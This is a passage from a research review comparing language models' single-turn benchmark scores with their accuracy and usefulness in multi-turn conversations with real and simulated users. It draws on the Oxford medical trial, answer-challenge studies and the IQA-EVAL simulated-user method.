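| Chen and colleagues, programming | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 | 93 |

In programming, the drop has clearly shrunk. Three of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested lost 3 points or fewer, whereas every model in the 2025 study lost far more except the weakest, whose score was low to begin with. In mathematics, whether the drop has shrunk depends on the test. GPT-5.5 lost 3 points when the facts arrived over three scripted turns, while GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 when a terse simulated user revealed them one at a time.

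In Chen and colleagues' study, accuracy averaged over eight models and four kinds of task fell from 92% to 55%. This 40% relative loss is about the same as in 2025, but it probably overstates the problem. On database queries, five very different models scored between 92% and 99% when given the complete task, but all scored 42% or 43% when the facts arrived over several turns. On calls to other software, Llama 3.1 8B scored highest at 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41%. These results suggest that the simulated conversations or the scoring limited how well any model could do. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the current drop may be smaller still.

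The order of models changed considerably in the mathematics part of the same study, where the rank correlation between the complete and spread-out versions was only about 0.36. But six of the eight models had scored within three questions of one another, out of 103, on the complete version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 98% of the complete problems correctly and GPT-5.6 Luna 95%, which is practically a tie. With the facts spread out, Luna led by 77% to 56%, a gap too large to be chance. The single-turn test had become too easy to reveal this difference.

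Training can also create such a difference. Graf and colleagues trained two versions of the small open model Olmo 3 7B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and added 20,000 artificial conversations to the training of one. Both versions scored 68.0% on MMLU. But when the judge compared each version's conversational replies with its own single-turn replies, the conversational ones won 44% of the time for the version trained with the added conversations and 35% for the other.

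### When the user changes their mind

Users also replace facts they have already given, or consider a change and then drop it. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a chef buys 4 bags of onions that weigh 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, for a total of $300. In two versions of the conversation, the user suggests partway through that the chef bought 2 bags, which would make the cost $150, and then either accepts or rejects the change. In a third version, the user asks two questions about the number of bags without suggesting any change.

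Across the eight models and four kinds of task, accuracy was 55% without interruption, 51% with the two harmless questions, 50% after an accepted change and 47% after a rejected one. Surprisingly, a rejected change lowered accuracy the most, even though it did not alter the correct answer. In 60% of the new errors after a rejection, the model's final response contained the rejected value. For example, a user considered raising a worker's pay from 80 to 90 cents a task and decided against it, but GPT-5.6 Luna still calculated with 90 cents.

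Repeated changes of mind made this worse. When the user proposed and rejected four changes in a row, accuracy fell by an average of 21 points across four of the models. It fell by 8 points when the user instead asked the same number of harmless questions, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the larger drop.

A user's change of mind can also reorder models that cope well when the facts arrive in pieces. In the programming tasks, a model listed as 3.7-Flash scored 99% when the user revealed the requirements gradually, ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna's 93%. When the user also accepted a new name for the program's main function, a trivial change to the task, Luna stayed at 93% and 3.7-Flash fell to 44%. 3.7-Flash still scored 95% when it got the new name directly in a single message.

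Tack and colleagues looked at bigger changes, in which the user moves to a related task and some of the earlier facts still apply. For example, someone might look for a restaurant and then ask to book it. GPT-5.5's accuracy in mathematics fell from 99% to 97% when the user revised two facts, but to 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice. It was 80.5% when the same conversation included two new facts, two revisions and two switches.

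All nine models tested on that last version lost between 15 and 22 points in mathematics. Because the losses were similar, the ranking stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. GPT-5.5 fell from joint first to fourth, but it was only 2.5 points behind the leader on 200 problems, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the study's programming tasks, some models ran out of permitted steps and scored zero, but those tasks test software agents rather than question answering.

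Longer conversations remain hard even for strong models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions early on that their couch is covered in cat hair, and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers that are easy to keep at home. A good answer leaves out lilies, which are toxic to cats. GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of 22 model configurations, but only 41% of its responses met every requirement. Ye and colleagues selected the dialogues partly for their difficulty, so this figure does not show how often models fail in ordinary conversations. No model was best in all six categories of the test, so the best choice depends on what users tend to do in a conversation.

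### When the user doubts the answer

A user can also challenge an answer without adding any facts. The model should then keep its answer if it was right and look for the mistake if it was wrong. The 2023 FlipFlop experiment tested this by following a model's first answer with "Are you sure?" or a similar challenge. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) recounts that the models often changed their answers, which often lowered their accuracy.

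Whether doubt helps or harms depends on how often each kind of change occurs. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple formula. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it gives up and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. After the challenge, its accuracy is

a(1 - k) + (1 - a)c

The challenge raises accuracy when a, the model's initial accuracy, is less than c/(c + k), where c is the rate at which it corrects wrong answers and k is the rate at which it abandons right ones. A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers for every wrong one, so the challenge raises its accuracy only if c is more than four times k.

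Lee tested this with small open models on multiple-choice questions, using the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply of limited length before giving their final answer. These are the results on MMLU, in percent, with the limit in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Model | Reply limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
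|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 13.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 70.5 | 74.3 | 12.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 66.0 | 71.7 | 13.6 | 43.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 59.0 | 61.2 | 19.7 | 33.7 |

When the two Qwen models had room to work through the question again, they corrected over 40% of their wrong answers, and the challenge made them more accurate. Under the short limit, they mostly had to stop before they finished reasoning, and the benefit disappeared. A test that allows only short replies can therefore make challenging a model's answer look more harmful than it is.

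The limit on reply length can change which model appears more likely to keep its correct answers when challenged. When the models had to reply immediately, OLMo-2-7B never changed its answer, while Qwen3-4B abandoned 6% of its correct answers. With long replies, OLMo abandoned 20% and Qwen3-4B 14%. An evaluator who tested only immediate replies would choose OLMo, but users who let the models explain themselves would find that Qwen3-4B keeps its correct answers more often.

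However, the order by accuracy stayed the same, with Qwen3-8B first, Qwen3-4B second and OLMo third. If two models have the same k and c, the formula multiplies the gap between them by 1 - k - c. At Qwen3-4B's rates with long replies, a 10-point lead would shrink to about 4 points without reversing. As with reworded questions, the order can reverse only if the two models respond differently.

Saadat and Nemzer found such a difference among stronger models. They asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and then challenged the answers with "Are you sure?" Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 131 right answers before the challenge and 132 after it, while another model fell from 133 to 67. A single-turn test gave no reason to prefer either of these two models, though Claude was right about twice as often after the challenge.

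The four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that Naveed and Fain tested diverged in much the same way when a scripted user pressured them. In both cases, the models started out very close. These results show that doubt can separate models that look equal, but not that it often reverses a large lead.

The wording of the challenge matters too. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model gave up right answers more often after "Are you sure?" than after an emotional appeal, while a Llama model did the reverse. Overall, the two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's formula, challenging such models would raise their accuracy only if they were initially right less than about a quarter of the time, and these models were initially right around 80% of the time.

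DeepSeek was similarly unsteady in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), keeping between 57% and 69% of its correct answers depending on how the user questioned them. A test with one fixed phrase covers only a small part of what users might say. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of challenge, including requests for a source and doubts about the model's competence, each in a mild, medium and strong version.

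These scripts also challenge right and wrong answers alike, whereas real users can be more selective. Suppose users challenge a share v of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones. The model's final accuracy is then

a - avk + (1 - a)wc

Two hypothetical models both answer 80% of questions correctly at first. One, the firm model, abandons 2% of its right answers when challenged and corrects 10% of its wrong ones. The other, the flexible model, abandons 20% and corrects 60%. If users challenge every answer, the firm model ends at about 80% and the flexible one at 76%. If they challenge half of the wrong answers but only a tenth of the right ones, the firm model ends at about 81% and the flexible one at 84%. An expert who notices most mistakes could therefore do better with the flexible model, while a beginner who questions everything could do better with the firm one.

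## From what the model says to what the user concludes

However a conversation goes, the user decides at the end which answer to submit. A right answer from the model raises the user's score only if the user adopts it, and some users are right even though the model never was. Let c be the share of conversations in which the model states the right answer, u the share of those in which the user adopts it, and r the share of the other conversations in which the user is right without it. The accuracy of users' final answers is then

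cu + (1 - c)r

Suppose model A gives the right answer in 90% of conversations, but the answer is hard to find in its long replies, so users adopt it only 60% of the time. Model B gives the right answer in 75% of conversations, and users adopt it 85% of the time. With either model, users are still right in 30% of the conversations where they don't adopt a right answer from the model.

A: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 57%

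B: 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 71%

B wins by 14 points although it states the right answer less often. It would have tied with A if users had adopted 66% of its right answers.

The formula can also be written as r + c(u - r), which shows more clearly how much each improvement would add. Stating the right answer in another 10% of conversations would raise A's result by only 3 points, because u is just 30 points above r. If users adopted A's right answers 10 percentage points more often, its result would rise by 9 points. Clearer replies would therefore improve A's result more than extra knowledge would, but only the extra knowledge would raise its single-turn score.

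In a substantial minority of the failed ChatBench conversations that the researchers examined, the model gave the right answer but the user did not adopt it.

### The Oxford trial

A trial at the University of Oxford measured models' medical knowledge, the information in their replies and the conclusions people drew. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if the symptoms were their own.

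Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache. The possible explanations include meningitis and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

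The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Command R+, made by Cohere, searches the internet before replying. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from the doctors' list. Each group gave 600 answers, and each model also answered 600 times by itself, given the full scenario.

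The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of at most about 48%.

The leading model changed from stage to stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition (%) | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 | |
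| Model mentioned one in conversation (%) | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 | |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right level of care (%) | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 | |

Ranking the models by participants' answers exactly reverses their ranking in conversation. An evaluator who scored only the transcripts would have picked Command R+, whose users named the fewest relevant conditions. But with only three models, an exact reversal happens by chance one time in six, so the individual gaps matter more than the reversal.

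When the models answered alone, the gaps between them were too large to be sampling noise, since 600 replies give a margin of about 2 points or less. In conversation, the published margins are about 6 points, so the intervals of all three models overlap. If the margins were about 4 points, as 600 independent conversations would give, Command R+'s lead over GPT-4o would be just outside the intervals, so the lead is probably real.

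In participants' answers, the intervals for GPT-4o and Command R+ barely overlap, and the difference between them is about two and a half standard errors. This is moderate evidence that Command R+ told users more than GPT-4o did, but that its users scored lower. GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3 could easily be chance, and these are the only two models whose order changed between the first row and the third. The trial therefore shows a very large drop in scores, but it doesn't establish that models rank differently alone than with users. Only the control group's lead over each of the other groups clearly exceeds the intervals.

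The results were different for choosing the level of care. GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 16 points when the models worked alone, but that lead almost disappeared when people used them. The reported test statistics imply that each group with a model scored within about 2 points of the control group. So people with a model were worse than the control group at naming the illness but about as good at deciding what to do, which is arguably more important for a patient. Accuracy was still low, averaging 43% across all four groups, when guessing would have given 20%.

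### Where the right condition got lost

In the trial, all three models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation with users than when given the full scenario, so c fell. Users also did not adopt many of the relevant conditions that the models mentioned. Final accuracy was at most 34.5%, so even if r was zero, users adopted a relevant condition in no more than about half of the conversations in which the model had mentioned one.

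Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in 7 of those 16 the user supplied more of it later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details.

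Two other people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words, including the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light. Only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important clue, but the model could have asked about it.

The scoring explains part of the gap in naming conditions. It didn't penalize wrong conditions, so a participant who listed every condition the model had mentioned would have scored between 66% and 73%. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more than that when they answered alone, they had more chances of a match, and some of the fall from 94.9% reflects shorter lists rather than poorer understanding. List length can't explain the results for level of care, where both people and models had to choose one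 of five options.

### Exam questions on the same conditions

Bean and colleagues tested whether medical exam scores predict where users go wrong. They selected 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. They gave each model five worked examples first, then compared its score on each condition with the results of the people who had used it for the matching scenario.

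The researchers compared exam scores with users' accuracy for each combination of model and scenario, 30 in all. In all 30, the exam score was higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions, and in 26 it was also higher than their accuracy on the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated. The researchers also tried simulated patients, but these predicted the real users' results poorly too.

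Some of that missing correlation will be noise. There were 40 exam questions about pneumonia but only 10 about subarachnoid haemorrhage and 6 about tinnitus, so one tinnitus question moved a model's tinnitus score by 17 points. The comparison is also mainly between conditions rather than models, testing whether a model that answers exam questions about gallstones well also helps people who have gallstones. Three models are too few to say whether MedQA would rank models in the same order as their users' results.

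### How users judge an answer

People consult a model mostly about things they don't already know, so they often can't judge an answer by its content alone. Having to choose from more than one suggestion makes this harder. In the Oxford trial, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

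Adding options can therefore raise c and still lower users' accuracy. Suppose one model names a single condition, which is right half the time, and users adopt it 80% of the time. Leaving aside cases where users find the answer without help, they are right 40% of the time. Another model names three conditions and includes the right one 75% of the time. If users pick one of the three at random, they are right only 25% of the time. To match the first model's users, they would have to pick the right condition in 53% of the conversations where it appears.

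This might be why Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions so often with so little effect, but the average of 2.21 suggestions can't confirm it because it covers all three models. A longer list is not always worse for the patient. If one of three possibilities is meningitis, a person may rightly go to hospital without knowing which of the three they have.

Users also judge an answer by how it sounds. Two participants in the close reading seemed to treat the model as a person when asked to explain their choices, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Fluency probably influences users in a similar way, as it seems to have done in Lee and colleagues' crossword experiment.

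A confident tone helps users only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Two hypothetical models, for example, might both state the right answer in 70% of conversations, so a script that only looks for the right answer would rate them equally. The first always sounds certain, so users adopt 80% of its right answers but are right only 10% of the time when the model is wrong. The second expresses doubt about most of its wrong answers and a few of its right ones. Users adopt 75% of its right answers, and because they reconsider when it expresses doubt, they are right 35% of the time when the model is wrong. Overall, the first model's users are right 59% of the time and the second's 63%.

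A longer reply could help users by including reasoning that lets them check the answer, or mislead them by including more options and more mistakes. The Oxford trial did not vary length, tone or the number of options separately, so it can't show how much each of them contributed.

Participants had some sense of when they were right, since they were more confident on average in their correct answers. Their opinion of the models was less reliable. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had named fewer relevant conditions. They could not have known this, because each person was in only one group.

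### When people follow wrong advice

People who learn to trust a more accurate model may accept its rare mistakes without checking, which would lower r and cancel part of the model's advantage. To look for this effect, Riedl and Weidmann used a statistical model of the ChatBench results to estimate how often a person who would have been right alone ended up wrong with a chatbot.

This happened on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama-3.1-8B. The advice was wrong on an estimated 31% of questions for GPT-4o and 58% for Llama. When it was wrong, it led people away from a right answer 10.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 12.9% with Llama. Llama did more harm mainly because it was wrong more often. A given mistake misled people no more easily when it came from GPT-4o, at least over nine questions with a chatbot whose name they didn't know. This might not hold for people who have used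 a good model for a year, because they may trust it more.

Nearly two thirds of the harm with GPT-4o occurred on questions where its advice was right. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that as advice improves, more of the remaining harm will come from the interaction. But their error rates of 31% and 58% are close to those in the single-letter test, which suggests that "right advice" means the model would have answered correctly by itself. Some of the users harmed on those questions may never have seen the right answer in their conversation.

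Users' own knowledge did little to protect them from ending up with a wrong answer they would have gotten right alone. Riedl and Weidmann divided people into three groups by their ability to answer the questions alone. In every group, people using GPT-4o ended up wrong on about 15% of the questions they would have gotten right alone, and right on about 70% of those they would have gotten wrong. With Llama, the figures were about 21% and 60%. More knowledgeable people lost more right answers in total, but only because they would have had more right answers alone. These figures are estimates from a statistical model, not direct counts, and its assumptions may have made the groups look more alike than they were.

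The same researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's suggested answer with an explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with this advice did worse than people without it. So r can be well below users' unaided score, because a wrong suggestion can replace an answer they would have found themselves. People also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI. The gap between two models therefore depends partly on how deferential their users are, since someone who defers to everything will do better with the more accurate model, while someone who ignores advice will do about equally well with both.

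Conversation seems to reduce this problem. In ChatBench, people were more accurate with the model than without it, even on questions the model could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that people and models achieve something together that neither could alone. If their analysis also used the single-letter scores here, the model may have been able to solve some of those questions in free text.

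### Working harder with a weaker system

Users can also make up for a weak system by putting in more effort. Search engine researchers found this long before chatbots. They usually scored search engines on fixed queries with average precision, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top of the results. At each relevant document, the evaluator calculates the share of results so far that are relevant, then averages these shares. If the only two relevant documents are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. The system's score is the mean of its average precision over many queries.

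In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000), Hersh, Turpin and colleagues gave real users the search method that had improved most on such a test. It did not help them find significantly more relevant documents. Turpin and Hersh followed this up with a question-answering task in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001). Twenty-four people searched for the answers to six questions with two systems that scored 0.27 and 0.35. The number of questions they answered correctly did not differ significantly between the systems, but people with the weaker system entered three times as many queries, as Smith and Kantor recount in *User Adaptation* (2008).

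The formula behind Access@5 gives the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, and it shows how extra queries could close the gap between two systems. If the attempts are independent, a system that succeeds 40% of the time per query reaches 1 - 0.6³ = 78% after three queries. This matches a system that succeeds 78% of the time on the first query, but takes three times the effort. An evaluator who measured only final-answer accuracy would rate the two systems equal, while one who limited users to a single query would find a 38-point difference.

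Smith and Kantor deliberately degraded a search engine's results to test whether users would compensate. Thirty-six people each carried out twelve searches for good sources on a topic. During the middle four searches, without being told, one group received Google's results from about the 300th place onwards, and another received results from varying, mostly low positions. People with the degraded results changed how they searched and found good sources as successfully as the control group. Those whose results always started around the 300th place did not take significantly longer.

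But users can only partly compensate for a worse system. In *The Good and the Bad System* (2008), Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues had 56 people search for 56 topics, with seven minutes for each. For every topic, they compared the best and the worst of three search engines, whose average precision was 0.20 and 0.05. People entered more queries with the worse engine (4.1 against 3.3) but saved fewer relevant documents (2.2 against 3.4).

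The difference in documents saved was no longer significant when Al-Maskari and colleagues looked only at the topics where the two engines' scores were closest in relative terms (0.14 and 0.11). Turpin and Hersh's result fits this pattern, since the better system in their experiment also led by about 30%. With only 24 people and six questions, they could also easily have missed a small benefit. Together, these experiments suggest that users' effort can make up for a moderate difference between systems but not a large one.

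Users may find it harder to compensate for a chatbot's failures than for a search engine's. Someone who gets a page of irrelevant search results knows the search failed and tries again. A wrong answer from a chatbot usually looks complete, so the user has less reason to send another message. In Lee and colleagues' quiz, people did send more queries to the three weaker models, but they remained much less accurate than people using TextDavinci. Compensating also takes time and motivation, so an experiment that pays people for correct answers probably encourages more of it than everyday use does.

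### Skill alone and skill with a model

Some people are better than others at getting useful answers out of a model, and they aren't always the people who know the subject best. Riedl and Weidmann separated the two skills with item response theory, a method for estimating people's ability and questions' difficulty together. If θ is a person's ability alone and β is the difficulty of a question, the chance of a correct answer is

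1 / (1 + e^-(θ - β))

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. For questions answered with a chatbot, Riedl and Weidmann replaced ability, θ, with the sum of the person's skill at working with AI and the model's contribution, and let each question's difficulty change. They can then estimate how much a model helps after allowing for who used it and which questions they got.

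Across the 667 people in the analysis, people's ability when working alone had a correlation of 0.34 with their skill at using AI. Three questions per person is very little to judge ability by, though, and among those who had answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64. The two skills therefore probably overlap more than they first appear to, but they still don't seem to be the same. Using the models also reduced the variance in ability between people by 59%, partly because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve.

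Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people who work well with AI are better at judging what the model knows and what they need to tell it. A language model rated users' messages for signs of this, such as explaining the context or pointing out a misunderstanding. Messages with higher ratings tended to get better replies, even when the researchers compared different questions from the same person. People with higher ratings also tended to answer more questions correctly with the chatbot, but there was no clear link when they worked alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because a well-specified message may get a better reply whatever the user was thinking, and individual human raters hardly agreed with one another about which messages showed these signs.

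If one model suited skilled people and another suited beginners, the ranking would depend on who took part. Riedl and Weidmann tested for this and found no sign that GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B was relatively better for people of higher or lower ability. This is reassuring for evaluators who can recruit only one kind of participant, but the test covered only two models and multiple-choice questions. Differences in skill with AI still add noise to any comparison in which each person uses a single model. Random assignment makes the groups equal on average, but in a small study one model can still get more skilled users by chance.

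### Newer models and models that interview the user

The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are far behind current ones. A stronger model would probably mention the right condition more often, but that alone might not be enough. If c is 70%, u is 45% and r is 10%, users score 34.5%, about what the best group in the trial achieved. Raising c to 100% would bring them to only 45%, roughly the level of people who used a search engine. For users to do much better, the model would also have to raise u, for example by suggesting fewer wrong conditions or making clear which one is most likely.

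The model could also lead the interview, as a doctor does, instead of waiting for the user to decide what to mention. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a much larger study of this approach, in which 13,917 Fitbit app users talked to one of five AI agents about their symptoms. The agents that first conducted a dedicated interview gave substantially more accurate diagnoses than those that let the user lead. The study could check accuracy only for the 1,228 users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis.

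A panel of clinicians also evaluated the cases of 517 of these people. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.56 times as high for the agents as for clinicians who read the same conversation. If the clinicians had been right half the time, for instance, the agents would have been right 72% of the time. This is good evidence that asking questions first helps a model collect the facts, and the participants were describing their own symptoms rather than a written scenario.

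However, the accuracy figures are for the agents' diagnoses, so they correspond to c and don't show what people believed or did afterwards. Participants in the Oxford trial saw a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations and still often failed to name it, so we can't assume that a better diagnosis from an agent would improve the user's own conclusion.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports four studies in which researchers developed assistants that ask clarifying questions about health, changing the presentation as well as the model. One early version asked questions for at least four turns before answering, while another answered immediately and also asked questions. A later version put its questions in a separate column from its answers, which could make the questions harder to overlook. Changes like these might raise both c and u, so an evaluator would need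 to measure the two separately to tell which had improved.

Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would answer the objection directly, but nobody seems to have published a repeat yet. It could train one group of users in what to tell a model and give another group a model that leads the interview. It would also need several models of similar ability, because the original had too few to show whether the model that performs best alone is also the best one for users.

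## Replacing people with simulated users

A trial that compares models of similar ability needs many conversations. If one model's users are right 70% of the time and another's 75%, an evaluator needs about 1,250 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid $5.33 for each conversation in which a person worked through a maths problem with a model. At that price, 1,250 conversations would cost about $6,700 per model. Conversations with a language model in the person's place cost at most $0.14 each, so 1,250 would cost at most $175.

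Such a simulated user gets a question or task, writes messages to the tested model, reads the replies and settles on an answer. Often an LLM judge, a language model that rates answers or conversations, replaces the human rater too. Tests with simulated users are also easier to repeat, because an evaluator can give every model the same simulated user and run the test again next year. With people, the result can depend on who takes part. In the same study, 34 pairs of people discussed the same maths problem with the same model, and in 35% of the pairs one person got the right answer and the other did not.

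Whether this gives the right order of models depends on how the simulated user behaves. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time when it has every fact it needs, but only 40% of the time when the user leaves one out. Model B asks for missing facts, and is right 85% and 65% of the time. If users leave out a fact in a share x of conversations, the models score

A: 0.9 - 0.5x

B: 0.85 - 0.2x

B leads when x, the share of conversations in which the user omits a fact, is above one sixth. If real users omit a fact in 40% of conversations, B leads by 77% to 70%. A simulated user that omits one in only 5% would put A ahead, 87.5% to 84%, and hide the rank reversal. A simulated user that omits facts too often can create a false reversal. If real users omit a fact in 10% of conversations, A leads by 85% to 83%, but a simulated user that always omits one would put B far ahead.

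### IQA-EVAL, step by step

*IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulated user for question answering and tests it on the quiz data that Lee and colleagues collected from people in 2022. The method has two stages, and the same language model usually performs both.

In the first stage, it plays the user. Its prompt gives it a role ("You are mimicking a human") and the task of choosing the correct answer to a question. It can ask the tested model one sub-question per turn, and it gives its answer when it has one. If the conversation reaches a set number of turns, it receives a new prompt requiring an answer. For the rounding question, the simulated user might first ask which numbers round to 500 and then ask about 559. The tested model receives only the latest message, as in the original quiz.

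The instructions also require each sub-question to include all the necessary information, such as the original question and its options. Many people in ChatBench left this information out. A simulated user that follows the instructions therefore can't test how models cope with underspecified questions, which is one of the main reasons the models' ranking could change.

In the second stage, the language model reads the questions, the correct answers, the conversations and the simulated user's final answers, then rates the tested model from 1 to 5 for fluency and helpfulness. Accuracy and the number of queries come directly from the conversations. Because the language model has the correct answers, it can give a lower rating for a confident mistake that would have fooled a real user.

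Li and colleagues also wrote four personas, based on a survey of the original participants. The expert learns quickly, the critical thinker wants only essential information, the adaptability seeker wants to be understood even when their questions are imprecise, and the clarity seeker wants clear explanations. Each persona changes the prompts in both stages. To imitate the original participants, they ran conversations with and without a persona, in proportion to the share of participants who fitted it.

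### Its agreement with people

The check against people covered three of the old models from the quiz. In each cell, the figures are for TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci, in that order:

| Who played the user | Accuracy (%) | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69 / 52 / 48 | 4.60 / 3.84 / 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 87 / 83 / 67 | 3.67 / 2.30 / 2.10 |
| Claude | 67 / 53 / 57 | 4.13 / 3.03 / 3.00 |
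| GPT-3.5 | 63 / 47 / 53 | 4.30 / 3.87 / 3.93 |

TextDavinci ranks first in every row. With two of the three simulated users, the other two models reverse their order on accuracy, but their accuracy with human users differed by only 4 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 presumably knew most of the answers already. With TextBabbage's help it got 83% of the questions right, while people got 52%, and TextBabbage can't have supplied that much knowledge. A simulated user that doesn't need the tested model's help makes all models look alike, and TextDavinci's lead over TextBabbage shrank from 17 points with people to 4 with GPT-4.

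GPT-4's ratings had an overall correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for Claude's and 0.51 for GPT-3.5's. With personas, GPT-3.5's correlation rose to between 0.63 and 0.69. Agreement was weaker when the models rated real people's conversations. For helpfulness, the correlation was 0.31 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for Claude. For fluency, it was 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Claude.

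This is odd, since a judge should agree better with a person about a conversation they have both seen. The higher figures may mostly reflect TextDavinci's clear superiority, which any judge would notice, and reveal little about why a particular person was satisfied or annoyed.

A higher correlation with people's ratings did not guarantee the same ranking of models either. The clarity seeker had the highest overall correlation, 0.69, but it rated Davinci slightly above TextBabbage for both helpfulness and fluency. People had clearly preferred TextBabbage on fluency, by 3.84 to 3.22. Only the expert persona ranked all three models as people did for fluency, and none of the four personas did for helpfulness.

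### Five models, two kinds of ranking

Li and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy alone does not always match its ranking in interaction. Their evidence comes from five newer models. GPT-3.5 played the user and the judge on 500 questions from AmbigQA and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives accuracy in percent and helpfulness out of 5:

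| Model | HotpotQA, alone | With simulated user | Helpfulness | AmbigQA, alone | With simulated user | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46 | 66 | 4.78 | 63 | 72 | 4.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 63 | 4.72 | 62 | 60 | 4.91 |
| Claude | 28 | 58 | 4.82 | 50 | 62 | 4.89 |
| Zephyr | 25 | 40 | 4.64 | 31 | 45 | 4.38 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 55 | 4.70 | 29 | 52 | 4.96 |

The two rankings nearly agree on accuracy. On HotpotQA, only Zephyr and Llama 2 swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 - (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. On AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 and Claude swap too, which gives 0.8. The models in each pair are within 2 points of each other on at least one of the two measures, so chance could account for the swaps.

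Llama 2 and Zephyr scored almost the same on their own, but the simulated user did better with Llama 2 than with Zephyr, by 15 points on HotpotQA and 7 points on AmbigQA. The HotpotQA gap is about five times its standard error. On AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 scored 62% by itself and only 45% with Zephyr's help. The models that tied on the single-turn test in MediQ also performed differently in interaction.

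Helpfulness agrees less well with accuracy alone, with a rank correlation of 0.6 on HotpotQA and about -0.2 on AmbigQA. But nine of the ten helpfulness scores lie between 4.6 and 5.0, and on AmbigQA the top four models are within 0.07 of one another. The AmbigQA correlation is negative almost entirely because of Llama 2, which ranked last on accuracy and first on helpfulness. Among the other four models, the correlation is about 0.6.

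A further experiment suggests that much of the conflict between accuracy and helpfulness comes from the choice of judge. Li and colleagues ran four of the models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, once with Claude 3 as user and judge and once with GPT-4. Claude 3 rated Llama 2 the most helpful of the four, at 4.90, with the others at 4.84 to 4.88. GPT-4 rated it the least helpful, at 3.20 against 4.12 for the top model. GPT-4's helpfulness ratings put the models in the same order as its accuracy when using them. The conflict may therefore come from judges that give nearly every model full marks. The results for these five models are weak evidence that accuracy and helpfulness diverge, and they give no reason to expect a different order on accuracy.

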